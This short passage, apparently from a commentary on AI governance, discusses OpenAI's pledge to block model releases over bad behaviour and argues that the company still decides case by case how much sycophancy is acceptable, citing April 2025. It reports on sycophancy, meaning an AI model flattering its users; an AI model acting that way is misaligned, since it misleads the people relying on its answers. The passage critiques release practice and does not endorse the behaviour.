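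OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour brings it closer to setting a limit on sycophancy, but the company can still decide case by case how much sycophancy is too much. That flexibility is useful while the measurements are poor, but it leaves the decision with the people who want to release the model, as it did in April 2025.
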